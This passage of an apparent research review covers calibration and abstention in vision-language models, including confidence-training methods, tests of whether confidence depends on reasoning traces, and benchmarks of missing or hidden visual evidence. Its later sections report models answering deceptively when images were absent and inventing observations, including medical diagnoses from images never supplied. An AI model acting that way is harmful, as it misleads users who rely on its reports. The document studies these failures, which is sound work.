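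The most relevant experiment presented the same problems either as pictures or as text. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. It solved nearly all the text problems, so its high confidence was justified. With pictures, it made many more mistakes but often remained highly confident. Since the content was the same, many of the extra mistakes must have come from misreading the pictures. Again, o3 was an exception, with an overall ECE of 0.037 for pictures and 0.081 for text.

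A model can have an ECE of 0.008 and still be unable to identify its own mistakes, because a constant confidence can also have a low ECE. Ferdous illustrates this with clean food photographs, where plots of accuracy against confidence looked the same for token probability and for a stated confidence that hardly varied.

Xuan and colleagues also tried having the model describe the image and state its confidence in that description, then answer the question with both in context. On the picture problems, ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 0.412 to 0.331 for InternVL3-78B. Higher accuracy explains part of this, but Skywork-R1V2-38B's ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.315 with no change in accuracy. For four of the five models tested, the method also did better than a two-round control in which the model answered first and then rated its answer. These figures describe only the final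 confidence, so they don't show whether the visual confidence was reliable.

### Two scores and how they combine

Training can change what a model's stated confidence reflects. After Du and colleagues' training, a single confidence score became more sensitive to noisy images. Cui and colleagues train a single score to reflect the quality of both the evidence and the reasoning. With either method, you still can't tell from a low score whether the problem is the image or the reasoning.

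Xiao and colleagues train models to state two scores with a method called VL-Calibration. The model writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then its answer. After a short analysis of its own confidence, it gives a visual score and a reasoning score from 0 to 10. Dividing these by 10 gives the visual confidence *v* and the reasoning confidence *r*. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

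$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

If the visual confidence *v* is 0.9 and the reasoning confidence *r* is 0.3, the harmonic mean gives an overall confidence of 0.45, while the ordinary average gives 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which makes sense because a good calculation based on a misread gauge usually still gives a wrong answer. In training runs that combined the scores in different ways, the harmonic mean gave an ECE of 0.098 and the ordinary average 0.145.

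The harmonic mean also makes the two scores hard to read as probabilities. Suppose the description is right 90% of the time, and the reasoning is right 90% of the time when the description is right. Both are then right 81% of the time. But two scores of 0.9 have a harmonic mean of 0.9, so the overall confidence would be too high. For the overall confidence to match accuracy, the model would have to state about 0.8 for each score.

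The position of the scores also matters. Xiao and colleagues' formula puts the visual score directly after the description, but their instructions put both scores at the end. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of text-only models, explains that confidence given before reasoning can depend only on the question, while confidence given after the answer can also depend on the reasoning and the answer. A visual score at the end may therefore fall because the model had trouble with the algebra, even if it read the diagram perfectly.

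### Training visual confidence without labels

Nobody has labelled whether each description in the training data is correct, so Xiao and colleagues need a substitute. They calculate a visual certainty score from the probabilities the model assigns while writing its description:

1. They hide a random 80% of the image patches and recalculate the probabilities of the possible next tokens at every point in the same description. The average KL divergence between the original and new probabilities, *D*, measures how much the description depends on the image.
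2. They calculate the average entropy, *H*, of the original next-token probabilities. It is low when the model strongly favours one token at each point.
3. They combine the two, with a tiny constant ε to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

$$S = \log(D + \epsilon) - \log(H + \epsilon)$$

For example, *S* is about 1.4 if *D* is 0.8 and *H* is 0.2, and about −1.4 if the values are swapped. A description therefore scores well if it depends strongly on the image and the model had little doubt about the wording.

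The main weakness is that a misreading can get a high visual certainty score, and training then encourages high visual confidence in it. In the boiler example, suppose the model misreads the needle as 1.0 bar and assigns nearly all the probability to that reading, so *H* is low. Hiding most of the image makes "1.0" much less probable, so *D* is high. Low *H* and high *D* together give the misreading a high score.

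Xiao and colleagues tested the score on 1,500 captions written by Qwen3-VL-4B, using Gemini 3 Pro to judge which were correct. The score ranked correct captions above faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.746. This was better than the other uncertainty scores they tried, but a faulty caption still ranked above a correct one about a quarter of the time.

Before using the score in training, they rescale it within each batch by subtracting the batch average, dividing by the standard deviation, and mapping the result to a value between 0 and 1. A description with an average score gets a target of 0.5, and one that scores two standard deviations above average gets 0.88. Because the targets are relative to the batch, a description with an average score still gets 0.5 even when every image is perfectly clear and the model describes them all correctly.

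Training uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - 2(\Phi - R_{\text{acc}})^2 - 0.4(v - \tilde S)^2$$

*R*<sub>acc</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *S̃* is the rescaled visual certainty. The middle term penalises overall confidence that doesn't match the outcome, and the last term penalises visual confidence that doesn't match the visual certainty.

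The last term distinguishes the two scores. Suppose the answer is wrong and the visual certainty is 0.4. A model that outputs 0.9 for visual confidence and 0.3 for reasoning confidence gets a reward of −0.505. If it swaps the two scores, the harmonic mean and the middle term stay the same, but the last penalty nearly disappears and the reward rises to −0.409. Without the last term, both versions would get −0.405, and training would not favor either. The reasoning score has no target of its own, so training moves it toward whatever value helps the overall confidence match the outcome.

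When an attempt does worse than average, Xiao and colleagues also adjust the penalty for each token of its description. They raise the penalty by up to 10% where visual certainty is low and lower it by up to 10% where visual certainty is high.

### What the training achieved

The main experiment trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. The table gives averages over thirteen benchmarks. RLCR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, trains the model to give a single confidence score, using the same kind of reward for accuracy and calibration.

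| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| One confidence (RLCR) | 70.4 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores, entropy as visual target | 68.8 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Two scores, KL divergence as visual target | 70.9 | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Two scores, combined visual target | 71.5 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method, with adjusted penalties | 72.7 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

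Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.421 to 0.098, but nearly four-fifths of that improvement came with RLCR's single confidence score. Asking for separate visual and reasoning scores barely helped until the visual score had its own target, as expected from the reward formula. Adding that target also made the confidence scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which a model cannot achieve just by lowering its confidence uniformly.

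The result also depended on how much of the image the researchers hid. With only 20% of patches hidden, ECE was 0.188, worse than RLCR's. Blurring the whole image worked almost as well as hiding 80% of the patches (ECE 0.105). The full method also lowered ECE on larger models, from 0.401 to 0.071 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

These numbers concern the combined confidence and the final answer. There is less evidence about the visual score itself. Xiao and colleagues labelled 1,000 responses by hand as visually correct or incorrect. The untrained model gave high visual confidence to both, while the trained model gave much lower visual confidence to the incorrect ones. This is encouraging, but an answer based on a misreading is usually wrong, so a score that only predicted wrong answers would also be lower for those responses. A more useful test would compare responses whose final answers are all correct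 or all wrong, for instance wrong answers with and without a visual error.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from problems in DynaMath, a mathematics benchmark. Their trained model's average confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218, while the untrained model's fell only from 0.926 to 0.698 and RLCR's from 0.937 to 0.532. They present this as a test of visual confidence, but RLCR has no separate visual score, so the figures may be for overall confidence. It is also much easier to detect that an image is missing than that it has been misread.

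A plot of the two scores shows that they often differ. When visual confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the scores measure different kinds of uncertainty. But two noisy estimates of the same quantity would also differ, so the spread doesn't show that either score tracks its own source of error.

In their review of failures, the most common cause of the trained model's fairly confident errors was that it had invented or misperceived something in the image. This fits the worry about confident misreadings.

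### Does confidence depend on the written trace?

A model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without checking its work. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to find out whether stated confidence depends on the preceding trace. It compares Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B before and after VL-Calibration.

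The first test replaces one part of the trace (the description, the reasoning or the answer) with an alternative, leaving the rest alone. The researchers then compare the probabilities of the possible confidence scores under different versions. They use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows how often the divergence was at most 0.1 in the 4B model, across four mathematics benchmarks:

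| Part replaced | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that confidence is largely independent of the trace, and that calibration training makes the problem worse. This doesn't follow for the description, because they told the model that wrote the alternatives to stay consistent with the image and keep the same final answer. If two descriptions are both true, a good visual confidence score should be the same for both.

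The comparison with the untrained model is also uneven because the trained model's divergence is an average over its two scores. If a new description changes the visual score and correctly leaves the reasoning score unchanged, averaging halves the measured change. The result for answers is harder to justify, since confidence should usually change when the stated answer no longer follows from the reasoning.

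In the second test, the researchers hid some or all of the trace by preventing later tokens from attending to it. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of the trace, then rose when they hid all of it. A trace with most of its words missing is a strange input, but hiding the whole trace leaves the model with an ordinary image, question and answer, much as if it had answered immediately.

The third test uses the model's expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of traces before training and 57.2% after. The researchers cut the trace just before each remark and again at the end of its sentence, and both times asked the model for its confidence in the same final answer. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases before training and 49.0% after, and it did not tend to fall overall.

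Whether confidence should fall after a remark like "wait, the needle is at 0.8, not 1.0" depends on what the remark leads to. If the model has just corrected an error, its confidence in an answer of 0.7 should rise. Comparing remarks that led to corrections with remarks that led to new mistakes would be more informative.

### Measuring the effect of the trace

Yang and colleagues turn the second test into a number called TGS-self, one of two versions of their Trajectory-Grounding Score. It is the model's average confidence with the trace visible minus its average confidence with the trace hidden. They treat a positive value as a sign that confidence depends on the trace, and a value near zero as a sign that it doesn't. The other version, TGS-pair, is described below. These are the averages over ten benchmarks:

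| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

After training, hiding the trace raised average confidence on eight of the ten benchmarks for the 4B model and nine for the 8B model. But the changes were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 4B model runs from −0.037 to 0.013.

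There is a deeper problem with TGS-self, which is that a perfect model would score zero. Let *x* be the image and question, *z* the trace and *y* the answer. The rules of probability require that

$$P(\text{right} \mid x, y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(\text{right} \mid x, z, y)\big]$$

where the average is over the traces that could have led to that answer. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time when nobody can see the trace. Half the traces are sound and make the answer 90% likely to be right, while the other half contain a slip and make it 50% likely. A model that reads every trace perfectly will state 0.9 or 0.5, which averages to 0.7, exactly its confidence without the trace. Its TGS-self is zero although the trace changed its confidence by 20 points every time.

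A positive value may even be a bad sign, because it means the model becomes more confident on average after reading its own trace, and both untrained models were already far too confident. *The Cost of Reasoning* found a similar inflation in token probabilities. The drop from 0.043 to around zero could therefore be part of the improvement from VL-Calibration. It would be more informative to measure whether seeing the trace helps the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

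TGS-pair is a better measure because it uses traces of known quality. Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes a good trace from the image, the question and the correct answer. The researchers then introduce one error into the description, the reasoning or the answer, and subtract the tested model's confidence in the bad version from its confidence in the good one. The final test set has 18,295 pairs for each kind of error. The average differences were all positive but small, and they were lower after training in both models.

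Errors in the description had the least effect. The visual error changes a median of only 1.6% of the words and leaves the correct reasoning and answer in place. If a model states one confidence in its answer, a small change in that confidence is defensible because the answer is still right. Some errors were also hard to spot. InternVL3.5-8B correctly identified which of two descriptions contained the error 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

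That explanation doesn't apply to VL-Calibration, because Yang and colleagues tested its separate visual score, which Xiao and colleagues define as the model's certainty about its description. Since visual errors had the smallest effect of the three, a false statement in the description must have lowered visual confidence by less than 0.053 on average in the 4B model and 0.065 in the 8B model. This is the strongest evidence that the visual score doesn't measure the model's certainty about its description.

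The gains in calibration also transferred unevenly. On two sets of more general visual questions, MM-Vet and GQA, the 4B model's ECE got slightly worse after training, rising from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA. The 8B model's ECE improved on both, but its TGS-pair on GQA fell from 0.145 to 0.011, so the model had become almost insensitive to the errors.

### Image or description?

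The results from Xiao and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues are compatible if the trained model's visual confidence depends mainly on the image rather than on its own description of it. Removing the image lowered confidence a great deal, while adding a false statement to the description lowered it very little. Hiding the trace would have little effect on such a model because the image stays in view. This explanation is plausible, but removing a whole image is a much bigger change than altering a few words.

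A model can also remain highly confident when given a written description instead of an image. When *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced LLaVA's images with detailed captions, accuracy fell but confidence stayed high, and ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.254. LLaVA was not trained with VL-Calibration, so a model that was may behave differently.

Even when the trace is hidden, it may also affect the stated confidence indirectly, through the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that models answering text-only questions form a representation of confidence at the position just after the answer, then retrieve it when asked to state a number. If the model processes its answer while the trace is visible, the answer's internal states could still contain information about the trace after the mask is applied. Yang and colleagues say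 the mask applies to all later tokens, but they also describe those tokens as the ones that produce the confidence, so it isn't clear whether the mask applies to the answer.

A decisive experiment would vary the image and the description separately. Pictures of gauges would suit it because their true readings are known. The question could be whether the pressure is below 1.2 bar, so that descriptions of 0.8 and 1.0 lead to the same answer and neither the reasoning nor the answer has to change much. If the needle is really at 0.8, the possible explanations predict different changes in visual confidence, compared with a clear image and a true description:

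| What visual confidence depends on | Clear image, description says 1.0 | Blurred image, description says 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The description alone | Little change | Little change |
| The image alone | Little change | Falls |
| Whether the description matches the image | Falls | Falls, since the match is harder to check |
| The type of question | Little change | Little change |

The first and last rows look alike because nothing in the text shows that 1.0 is false. The researcher could separate them by changing the hedging in the description, for example by writing that the needle "seems to be near" 0.8. Visual confidence should then fall if it depends on the description, but not if it depends only on the type of question.

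The researcher should also block the model's access to each source in turn. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, have already done this for answers, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On synthetic counting tasks, blocking attention to the image tokens reduced accuracy if the model had not yet written down the colours it needed, but had much less effect once it had. Replacing the image's stored states with those of another image produced the same pattern. Answers therefore depend on the text once it contains the necessary facts. The same interventions could test whether confidence also depends on the text from that point.

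For a convincing test, the researcher would need to block the model's attention to the image while it processes the question, the reasoning and the answer, as well as the confidence score. Osaka and colleagues found that even with identical written text, the effect of blocking depended on whether the model could attend to the image while it processed the question. Information from the image can evidently persist in the states of other tokens.

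The best outcome measure would be the AUROC for how well visual confidence separates the model's true descriptions from its false ones. If the AUROC stays the same with the description hidden but drops to 0.5 with the image blocked, visual confidence depends on the image. If it drops only when the description is hidden, visual confidence depends on the description. Asking for the pressure in pounds per square inch would then test reasoning confidence, which should fall while visual confidence stays the same.

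If visual confidence depends only on image quality, it could warn a user about steam on a dial's glass, but it would not warn them when the model misreads a clear dial.

### Is stated confidence a measurement?

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that judging stated confidence by calibration is a category error. Calibration suits signals that resemble measurements, such as token probabilities. When a model writes "I'm 95% sure", however, it is giving testimony, like a witness reporting what they saw. We judge a witness partly by their reasons and by how they respond to grounds for doubt. The paper proposes three standards:

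- Confidence should fall when there is a good reason to doubt the claim, such as an obstruction in the image.
- Confidence should fit the reasons that the model gives.
- What the model says should be coherent with what the image shows.

The paper illustrates its argument with a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items with noise, obstructions, challenges in text and pressure that offered no new evidence. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum under mild degradation. With so few items, the test is more an example of the problem than an estimate of how common it is.

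A model's stated confidence can be both testimony and a measurement of its internal state. Kumaran and colleagues took Gemma 3 27B's internal state just after its answer to a question on which it had low confidence, and inserted it into the model's processing of a question on which it had high confidence. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The states at this position explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the token probabilities of the answer. Stated confidence in that model therefore partly reflects an internal quantity. It also separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. The questions contained no images, so stated visual confidence may work differently.

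Users also need the model's stated confidence to be calibrated, whatever that number is called. Someone deciding whether to add water to a boiler needs to know how often the model is right when it states 0.9, and good reasons can't supply that figure. Measuring calibration separately for clear and degraded images can also reveal some cases where the model's report of its own confidence is unreliable. A model that states 0.95 for both is overconfident on the degraded images if it is right less than 95% of the time on them.

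The standard that confidence should fit the reasons adds a requirement beyond calibration. A model could estimate its confidence accurately from the image and then write a description unrelated to that estimate. Its confidence could be perfectly calibrated, even on degraded images, but a user could not rely on the description to learn why confidence was low. TGS-pair tests for part of this problem, and VL-Calibration's visual score does poorly on that test.

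## Whether models say when they cannot see

When an image does not settle a question, a model can decline to answer instead of stating a low confidence. Researchers call this abstention. Someone asking about a boiler gauge needs to know if they forgot to attach the photograph or if their thumb is hiding the needle. Models tested in 2025 and 2026 often answered confidently in such cases without mentioning the problem.

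### Questions with no image at all

A missing image should be the easiest case, since the language model receives no image tokens and an ordinary program could detect the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. OpenAI classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned, compared with 9% of responses from o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking.

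OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by removing important content from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. Training can evidently teach a model to report a missing image, but this may not carry over well to other kinds of unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of such questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53%, compared with 44% for o3.

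Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of CharXiv questions that two of them tried to answer without the charts:

| Rules for the output | GPT-5.1 Thinking (%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Lenient | 34.1 | 54.0 |

OpenAI partly blames strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention a missing chart. But the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient rules, so strict instructions can explain at most about 35 points of the 55-point rise. Deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two models, so a model can become more honest overall while becoming less likely to admit that a chart is missing. The earlier 9% may not be comparable, because OpenAI said that test counted deceptive responses rather than attempted answers.

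*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images without sending the images. On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

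GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The rate therefore excludes invented descriptions that express uncertainty, but it would include a confident reply that did not describe an image.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. The models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces for developers. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that advantage. The line is false, so the error is not entirely the model's, but software could easily add such a line and then lose the file.

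With this line in the prompt, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any images. The model named a disease more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma.

Standard benchmarks may encourage this behaviour, because a model can score well on them without seeing the images. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images and 76% with them. Guessing would give about 25%. Accuracy fell when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that proceeds as if the image were there can exploit patterns in the questions that it does not use when openly guessing. A benchmark that counts only right answers also gives no credit for pointing out that the image is missing.

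They also report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, but that ratio is not corrected for random guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

### Images that lack the necessary evidence

More often there is an image, but it doesn't show what the question requires. No simple program can detect this, and confidence scores may not help either, as the dark food photographs showed for two small models. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, CertainlyUncertain, that creates unanswerable questions by inpainting, or replacing part of an image with generated content. For example, an editor might remove a mug from a photograph and then ask what colour it is. The benchmark uses the older division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rather than the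 one between perception and inference. Its scoring needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out many closed models, and the edits can leave traces in the image.

TRAPSBench avoids edited photographs by using a physics simulator. It has 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable version, called the control, and an unanswerable one, called the void. There are four sets:

- In 202 pairs, the void video hides the outcome of an event, for instance by putting a wall in front of it.
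- In 500 pairs, the void video stops before the outcome of a chaotic process, such as a ball falling through pegs or dice tumbling down steps.
- In another 202 pairs, the control video from the first set stays the same, but the question asks for a detail that no video could show.
- In another 500 pairs, the control video from the second set stays the same, but the question has a false premise. One question asks for the weight of the colour red.

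The hidden outcomes test perceptual uncertainty because the model's view is blocked. The shortened videos are harder to classify as perceptual or inferential. A model may see every ball clearly and be unsure only about what happens next, which is inferential uncertainty, but knowing the balls' positions and speeds more precisely would reduce that uncertainty.

Pramono and colleagues score each model with this formula:

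$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention} - \text{false abstention})$$

Accuracy is the share of control questions that the model answers correctly. Correct abstention is the share of void questions on which it abstains, and false abstention is the share of control questions on which it abstains. The score is accuracy multiplied by the difference between correct and false abstention. When allowed to say "I don't know", a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had 79.0% accuracy, 88.9% correct abstention and 7.4% false abstention on the hidden outcomes, so its score was 0.790 × (0.889 − 0.074), or about 0.64.

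A model that always abstains gets zero because it answers no control question correctly. A model that never abstains gets zero because both abstention rates are zero. A model that abstains at random gets about zero because the two rates are nearly equal.

However, the score depends on accuracy as well as abstention. A model that abstained perfectly would still score no more than its accuracy, and the answers to some control questions are hard to see. In the original version of the benchmark, when the video showed the colour on top of a die, the average model named it correctly only 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six colours. The parts of the score are therefore more informative than the total.

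### What changes when models may say "I don't know"

The standard prompt tells the model that it is part of a robot and should give a final answer, and it doesn't mention abstaining. A second prompt adds that the model should not guess if the evidence is insufficient, and should say "I don't know". The table shows six of the sixteen models, first with the standard prompt and then with the added instruction. The scores are averages over the four sets, so they don't follow exactly from the other columns:

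| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct abstention (%) | False abstention (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 → 65 | 49 → 78 | 1.5 → 4.3 | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72 → 71 | 30 → 86 | 1.5 → 4.9 | 0.197 → 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72 → 71 | 18 → 64 | 0.7 → 1.7 | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 70 → 71 | 38 → 66 | 1.4 → 2.8 | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 → 52 | 28 → 39 | 1.1 → 8.9 | 0.142 → 0.155 |
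| Gemma 4 E4B | 47 → 46 | 43 → 76 | 2.8 → 25.6 | 0.160 → 0.215 |

The best score was 0.292 with the standard prompt and 0.568 with the added instruction. For the larger models, the instruction greatly increased correct abstention but barely increased false abstention, so these models could evidently distinguish many of the void questions from the control ones when instructed to. Gemma improved, but it also began to refuse a quarter of the answerable questions.

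Some of the low scores under the standard prompt may arise because the model is told to give a final answer and so offers its best guess. A guess is not unreasonable for a ball about to leave a seesaw, but the user can't tell that the answer is a guess.

### Flawed questions and invented evidence

Models rejected flawed questions more often than they noticed missing visual evidence, about four times as often for the median model. This ratio depends heavily on how obvious the flaws are. For example, a model can reject a question about the weight of a colour without seeing the video. The ratio also comes from the original benchmark, before Pramono and colleagues removed duplicate videos and corrected wrong answers.

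The pairs with hidden outcomes are a fairer comparison, because their flawed questions ask about details that sound as if they might be visible. On the corrected version, the published rates give a median ratio of about 3.3 between abstention on flawed questions and abstention on hidden outcomes. GPT-5 Pro abstained on 27.1% of the flawed questions and 10.7% of the hidden outcomes. The difference is common but not universal, since Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained slightly less on the flawed questions (40.8%) than on the hidden outcomes (44.1%).

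When models did answer a void question, they usually made up evidence. Pramono and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify about 100 such answers from each of six models. Depending on the model, between 87% and 99% of the answers contained an invented observation. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a hidden object entering the frame, hitting a wall and bouncing back, and gave exact times for the entry and the impact. Two people classified 100 of the answers without seeing Claude's labels, and they agreed with Claude almost completely about which ones contained invented observations.

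Each of these invented events is a perceptual error by the definition used so far, but it may not have caused the answer. The model may have reached the answer first and then described events that would justify it.

### Mixed effects of reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning helped some models abstain and made others worse at it. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly on 49% of void questions when it reasoned and 34% when it didn't. The gap was widest for hidden outcomes (44.1% and 14.4%) and smaller for the shortened videos (42.7% and 39.1%).

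The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B had a correct abstention rate of 29%, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. But with permission to say "I don't know", the reasoning version had the higher rate, 74% compared with 66%. Reasoning may therefore have made the model more inclined to answer rather than less able to notice missing evidence. Alibaba trained the two versions differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

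More reasoning did not consistently improve GPT-5's abstention either. Its correct abstention rate was 12% with no reasoning, 9% with medium effort, 10% with high effort and 18% in the Pro version.

Pramono and colleagues also looked for doubts that appeared in the reasoning traces but not in the final answers. They found them in 24% of the sampled failures from Qwen's reasoning version and 20% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that Gemini sometimes abstains when its reasoning contains doubts, while Qwen answers anyway. These percentages can't show how often doubt leads to abstention, because the sample contains only questions that the model answered.

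### Looking for the missing evidence inside the model

Pramono and colleagues argue that models detect missing evidence but don't report it. To test this, they trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to distinguish void videos from their controls. Within a single set, probes did this perfectly from the first layer, in this model and in two others. This is weak evidence for their claim, because a void video looks different from its control and a probe could be detecting the wall, much as Vo and colleagues' probes may have detected blur.

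They therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column uses only void questions that the model had wrongly answered, along with their controls:

| Trained on | Tested on | Best layer | AUROC | AUROC, answered voids only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcomes | Shortened videos | 9 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| Shortened videos | Hidden outcomes | 9 | 0.882 | 0.866 |
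| Hidden outcomes | Unobservable details | 21 | 0.882 | 0.830 |
| Hidden outcomes | False premises | 9 | 0.913 | 0.866 |
| False premises | Hidden outcomes | 2 | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| Unobservable details | Shortened videos | 7 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| False premises | Unobservable details | 20 | 0.573 | 0.507 |

The last column shows that the probes do more than predict whether the model is about to abstain. The third and fourth rows are the best evidence against the objection about walls. In the flawed-question sets, the void and the control use the same video, so a probe that detected only walls would score 0.5, but these probes scored 0.882 and 0.913.

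But all these scores are hard to interpret because of how Pramono and colleagues chose the layers. For each transfer, they report the score from the best of 37 layers, chosen using the test set's labels. The void and control items in that set differ systematically, either in the video or in the question, so even a meaningless probe can score well above or below 0.5, depending on its direction. If such a probe scored anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 across the layers, choosing the best layer would give 0.7. Fixing the layer in advance would remove this problem, and applying the same selection to probes trained on shuffled labels would show how large it is.

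The fifth row also calls for caution, because layer 2 is very early for the model to have compared the question with the video and judged the evidence insufficient. That probe may rely on something simpler. The result in the last row is close to chance even though both sets contain flawed questions, so if the model has one general signal for missing evidence, this probe did not detect it.

The same tests gave similarly mixed results on Gemma 4 E4B (AUROCs from 0.657 to 0.998) and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B (0.522 to 1.000).

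### Making the model abstain

Pramono and colleagues also tested whether such a signal affects the answer. They took the average hidden state for the void items in one set, subtracted the average for the controls, and scaled the difference to a length of 1 to get a direction *v*. While Qwen3-VL-8B processed items from another set, they changed its hidden state *h* at layer 20:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

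A positive α should make the model abstain on control items, and a negative α should make it answer void ones. The table shows abstention rates before and after a push of size 10, with permission to say "I don't know" and 50 pairs per test:

| Direction taken from | Applied to | Controls, positive push (%) | Voids, negative push (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcomes | Shortened videos | 18 → 90 | 76 → 0 |
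| Unobservable details | Shortened videos | 18 → 100 | 76 → 4 |
| Unobservable details | Hidden outcomes | 0 → 48 | 46 → 14 |
| Shortened videos | Hidden outcomes | 0 → 2 | 46 → 40 |

The directions from unobservable details can't represent a wall, because the videos they came from were identical. The last row is also a control, since it shows that the size of the push alone does not make the model abstain.

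These results show that the model has directions that control abstention, but they don't show that those directions represent missing evidence. The control videos contain everything needed to answer the question, but the model abstained on up to 100% of them after the push. A direction that encoded only "decline to answer" would have the same effect, and Pramono and colleagues accept that theirs may partly reflect a general tendency to hedge. The negative push is more informative because it removed abstention that occurred without any intervention, so natural abstention seems to depend on the same direction.

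With the standard prompt, a positive push raised abstention on control items from 0% to only 1%, averaged over eight combinations of sets. Pramono and colleagues infer that this prompt blocks the signal from reaching the output. The block was partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, where the same kind of push raised abstention from 13% to 50%. The block therefore can't be the general reason models fail to abstain.

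### Is expression the bottleneck?

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the main problem is expression rather than perception, but this leaves out the inference between the two. The model has to see that a wall hides the collision, infer that the question therefore can't be answered, and then say so. A probe that detects the wall is evidence only of the first step. A model that sees the wall but doesn't conclude that the question is unanswerable has made an inferential error.

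The best evidence for their view comes from prompting rather than from the probes. With low reasoning, adding one instruction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on hidden outcomes from 21.9% to 88.9%, so the model could recognise most of the cases where the outcome was hidden. But the instruction may have prompted it to check the evidence when it otherwise would not have, rather than to report a judgement it had already made.

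Prompting supports the opposite conclusion for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that most of the internal evidence comes from. On the corrected benchmark, the same instruction left its abstention rate on hidden outcomes at about 11% and raised the rate on shortened videos only from 0.2% to 7.8%. If expression were the only obstacle, permission to say "I don't know" should have helped much more. The steering experiments used the original benchmark and a different configuration, in which the model already abstained on 46% and 76% of such videos before steering. They may therefore provide little evidence about the model under the conditions where it fails most often.

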